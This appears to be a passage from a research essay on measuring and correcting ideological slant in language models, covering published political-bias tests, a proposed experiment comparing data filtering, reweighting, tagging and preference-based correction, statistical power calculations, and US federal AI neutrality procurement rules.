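In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness made up of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for similar help from opposite political sides, and a grading model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed with a system prompt and with reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as not revealing a political side.

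Grok 4's high score came four months after the episode on X. The two are consistent because a score measures a model under one set of instructions, and the version on X had different ones. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they change the system prompt.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's rhetoric, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political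 bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

### What a correction could miss

Both tests start from a list of political topics, so a model could pass either one and still rely on a subculture's premises when answering nonpolitical questions, such as why a girlfriend left or why a parish is half empty. Comparing paired answers doesn't solve this. A model asked to defend stricter divorce laws in one request and easier divorce in another could take hypergamy for granted in both answers, and the grader would find them equally good.

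A preference pair can target the premise. For the question about the girlfriend, both answers could give the same sensible advice at the same length, but the rejected one would present hypergamy as a fact, while the preferred one would leave it out or identify whose theory it is. The correction might spread to subjects outside the training pairs, since slants spread that way. But the work on slanted economics answers suggests that the spread can be uneven. Weeber and colleagues tested their models on the same eight policy issues that their training data covered, so that test doesn't show whether the effect spreads to other subjects.

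A model that gives balanced answers may still treat the people who argue with it unequally. The chatbots that Elbouanani and colleagues studied had all been through post-training, yet they accepted left-wing users' arguments more readily. Some of the largest differences were on questions of authority, which matters for traditionalist Catholics because their case depends heavily on the authority of tradition. Preference training could address this with pairs in which users with different politics offer equally good arguments for the same conclusion, and the preferred answers treat both users alike.

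A model trained only on plain-English questions may learn to give balanced answers about "the reformed Mass" but still give slanted ones when users say "Novus Ordo", the community's own term. OpenAI found that charged wording draws out more bias, which makes this plausible, though its charged questions use the language of the main American parties. To check, a developer could write each test question in both plain words and the community's terms, and train on only the plain version. If the jargon still produced slanted answers, the correction would have failed for the users most likely to ask.

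## How could the four remedies be compared fairly?

Nobody appears to have tested filtering, reweighting, tagging and post-training correction on the same ideological corpus. The evidence for each comes from different models, subjects and measures, so nobody can yet rank them. The nearest precedent is *Alignment Pretraining*, but it concerned writing about AI and had no tagged version. An experiment on a subculture's writing could copy its design and add a tagged version.

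### Six versions of one model

Suppose the subculture is traditionalist Catholicism. Researchers would start with an ordinary web corpus, remove all the traditionalist writing they could find, and add back a known set of essays. They would then know which documents came from the community and could count how many a classifier missed. Which web corpus they choose probably matters little, since Ceron and colleagues found that ordinary curation barely changes political content.

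| Version | Pretraining data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Essays included | Ordinary |
| Filtered | Flagged documents replaced with other web text | Ordinary |
| Reweighted | Essays included, with more writing by others on the same subjects | Ordinary |
| Tagged | Flagged documents labelled as traditionalist | Ordinary |
| Corrected | Same as untouched | Ordinary, plus balanced preference pairs |
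| Tagged and corrected | Same as tagged | Ordinary, plus balanced preference pairs |

These six versions need only four pretraining datasets, because the corrected ones reuse the untouched and tagged base models. The last version combines tagging and correction because they may depend on each other. Labels could teach the model who holds which views, and the correction could teach the assistant to attribute those views instead of adopting them.

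Filtering and tagging should use the same classifier, or the experiment will partly compare classifiers. Repeating both with the true list of essays in place of the classifier's labels would show how much of any failure comes from the classifier's mistakes. Reweighting should aim for the same balance of opinion that filtering produces. In the Mass attendance example, it would take 70 new pages giving other explanations for every 100 existing pages to match the effect of deleting every traditionalist page.

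The uncorrected versions also need extra preference training, on subjects such as cooking, so that all six get the same amount. Even balanced finetuning made GPT-4.1 less guarded in Graham and colleagues' experiment.

Each dataset should have several versions, with essays making up, for example, 0.005%, 0.1% and 1% of the tokens. The lowest share is close to the estimated share of the manosphere's main forums in a web crawl. If a model trained on that version without any remedy answers like one that never saw the essays, there is nothing to remedy at that share. The higher shares would show whether the tests can detect a slant at all. But a community's 800 million tokens of writing would have to appear about six times to make up 1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, which would mix the effect of a larger share with the effect of repetition.

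### Separating the ideology from its subject

Training a model on traditionalist essays also exposes it to a lot of writing about liturgy, in long and rather formal prose. To isolate the effect of the ideology, the researchers would train a parallel set of models on a control corpus that matches each essay with a text of similar length on the same topic, written in the same month by someone outside the community. CSMaP's state-media experiment matched its articles by topic and date. The researchers could check the match in style by training a classifier to distinguish the two corpora using only sentence structure and punctuation. If it can't, the styles are close enough.

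For essays that have no counterpart, a language model could write two versions, one that keeps the traditionalist premises and one that leaves them out. Graham and colleagues similarly had Claude write every variant of an economics answer in a single reply, so that the variants would differ only in stance or tone. Both versions of an essay would have an AI's phrasing, so that phrasing couldn't explain a difference between the models trained on them.

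The estimate is then

effect of the ideology = shift after the community's corpus − shift after the control corpus

where each shift is measured from a model that saw neither. If the traditionalist essays move answers by 9 points and the matched texts move them by 4, the ideology accounts for 5.

### What to measure

The experiment needs to measure at least five outcomes. The first is the model's stance on subjects the essays cover and on subjects they never mention, such as border policy. The others are belief in the community's factual claims, accuracy in describing the community to an outsider, ability to write in its voice on request, and general capability. The tests described earlier, including questions in plain words and in the community's jargon, would work for stance and belief.

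A good remedy should change the model's default stance without reducing its ability to describe traditionalism or write in a traditionalist voice. If the researchers measured only stance, a remedy that made the model ignorant of traditionalism would look like a success, even though the model could no longer explain the traditionalist case or help historians, moderators and novelists who need that knowledge.

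Both abilities are easy to overrate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns that a model can rely on stereotypes when a prompt names a group. A sermon full of Latin and complaints about guitars differs from the model's usual prose, but a traditionalist might find it absurd. Members of the community should therefore grade the model's sermons mixed with real ones, without knowing which are which. They could also mark errors in the descriptions. Outsiders who have read only a description could try to predict how members would answer a new question.

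For these outcomes, the researchers should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, perhaps 5 points, and require the results to rule out a larger loss. Finding no significant difference would not show that a remedy is harmless, because small tests often miss real differences.

### How many questions, and how many runs?

Suppose one version blames the rite in 50% of its answers and another in 55%. The number of independent questions each version must answer to detect a difference d is about

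n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the typical rate. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570. Comparing five remedies with the untouched model gives five chances of a false alarm. Cutting the risk for each comparison to 1% raises n to about 2,340.

Many tests are much smaller than this. With 144 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points for one model's rate and nearly 12 for the difference between two models. The true difference would have to be about 16.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

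Asking every version the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions draw the slanted answer from any model. If two versions' answers have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the number halves to about 780. Testing whether tagging and correction work better together than their separate effects would predict doubles the number needed, because it compares two differences instead of two rates.

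Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps much less. For k prompts with m answers each, the number of independent answers they are worth is

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Ten answers to each of 144 prompts make 1,440 answers, but if ρ is 0.6 they are worth only 225. Even unlimited sampling could not raise that above 240. The safest course is to average the answers to each prompt, as Graham and colleagues did, and treat the prompt as the unit. Paraphrases of a question should count as the same prompt.

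Asking more questions can't make up for too few training runs. Tice and colleagues' error bars, for instance, reflect eight ways of presenting the questions but not chance variation between runs. If scores from repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a margin of error of more than 8 points, even with unlimited questions. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about seven runs of each version. The 3-point figure is a guess, so a few pilot runs should come first to estimate it.

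A run at Tice and colleagues' scale takes about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Seven runs on each of the four datasets would take 560,000 GPU-hours, with one dose and no control corpus. Testing three doses, with a control corpus at each, would take 168 runs and 3.4 million GPU-hours. Computing time is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 530 GPU-hours, and all 168 runs would take less than 90,000. But small models answer questionnaires badly, and the share of training text needed to teach a model something can depend on the model's size. A sensible plan is to run the full set on small models and repeat the most informative comparisons on large ones.

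### What counts as corrected?

The researchers can measure how much a remedy changes a model without deciding how the model should end up, but they have to decide that before they can call the change a correction.

One target is the spread of opinion in some population, which Wu and Bodhwani call distributional pluralism. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is how often the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is how often people in population g do. The attraction is that surveys supply the target, so the developer doesn't have to invent it. But the developer does have to choose the population. Suppose 30% of regular churchgoers blame the reformed rite, but only 10% of the public does. Filtering that lowers the model's rate from 34% to 20% takes it further from the churchgoers and closer to the public.

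A model can also match the whole population while being badly wrong about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size favour an option at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that reverses the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50%. Surveying smaller groups separately reduces this problem, but if traditionalists are 1% of the public, a survey of 1,000 people will include only about ten of them, too few for a reliable estimate. Popular opinion is also poor evidence about why Mass attendance fell.

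A developer could instead train the model to decline to take sides. This limits the model's influence over users and is fairly easy to check, but it leaves people without help on the questions where they may most want it. Someone who asks why a relationship ended can't use an answer that avoids every disputed idea about men and women. A model can also decline to give an opinion and still assume a premise such as hypergamy. The developer must also decide which questions are disputed enough to avoid.

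The remaining target is a fair description of each view. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a way to test this. They measure how much people on opposing sides of an issue approve of each response. They discard any response that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other, then choose from the rest the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

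This rule explains why a refusal can fail. Suppose 40% of each side approves of a refusal, while 70% of one side and 68% of the other approve of a two-sided answer. Approval of the refusal is more even, but more people on both sides approve of the two-sided answer.

Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The prompts came from Reddit posts. Five commercial models answered each prompt in their usual way, and GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. The balanced answer met the standard most often. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of it was less than 10% below their approval of an answer that took their own side. Every model's usual answers leaned liberal on average, except Grok's.

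These results are encouraging for policy disputes with two large camps, but a subculture is a harder case. Giving a small community a paragraph in every answer would exaggerate its importance, and adding one group's view can lower another group's approval. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluded questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval is a doubtful guide to facts, since people may approve of a wrong answer that favors their side.

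Fair description still seems the best main target for this experiment, provided that the model states well-supported facts plainly. For example, it would state as fact that attendance fell, but it would say who believes that worship exists to honour God. Little research addresses this target. Of the 38 entries for studies in Wu and Bodhwani's table of the field, only four concern coverage of the range of views, and all four use a whole population as the reference. None examines whether the members of a particular group find their own range of views in the answers.

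### The American neutrality rules

For companies that sell to the US government, the target is partly a legal matter. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not cover the private market.

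The exception for requested judgments lets a model write a sermon in a traditionalist's voice when asked. But the word "intentionally" gives vendors a reason to leave alone any slant that a model picked up from web text. That slant was presumably not intentional, while filtering or correcting it is a deliberate choice that an official might call ideological. The order reduces this risk by letting vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such things as system prompts and test results.

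The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. Agencies may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, but the guidance sets no common test or passing score. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

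The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has since softened its version in the final clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June 2026 draft was stricter than the March one because it dropped a phrase that had asked contractors only for "commercial efforts". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause removes the ban on embedding partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

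That phrase nearly describes a subculture's premise appearing in a default answer, but the clause gives no way to identify such a premise. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people will disagree about what counts as ideological. Contractors must still supply documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

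The clause has applied since 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking is still to come. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates, which the Pentagon's branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

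A developer could defend any of three standards as neutral: matching a population, declining to take sides, or describing each view. None of these rules determines which standard to use, so a published comparison should score every version against all three.

### The remedies side by side

Until someone runs such an experiment, the four remedies can only be compared using studies of other kinds of text. The strongest results below concern biology, the behaviour of AI systems, invented facts and party politics.

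| Remedy | What it changes | Strongest evidence | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which documents the model sees | O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biological knowledge without measurable harm to other abilities | New pretraining, and the loss of critics' and neighbours' writing | The ideas return through summaries, paraphrases or web search |
| Reweighting | How much of each view the model sees | Added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* | Writing or finding the extra text, and deciding what it should say | The effect stays close to questions that resemble the added text |
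| Tagging | What the model links each view to | Slocum and colleagues stopped models believing false claims by presenting them as a role to play, though plain warnings mostly failed | Labelling a whole corpus, with disputed judgments about who belongs where | The model adopts the view anyway, or the label becomes a switch for it |
| Post-training correction | Which answers the assistant prefers to give | Agiza and colleagues shifted chatbots' politics with under 3,000 preference pairs | Good answer pairs for every kind of question, and repetition for each new model | Premises survive in unfamiliar questions, and later finetuning can undo the change |
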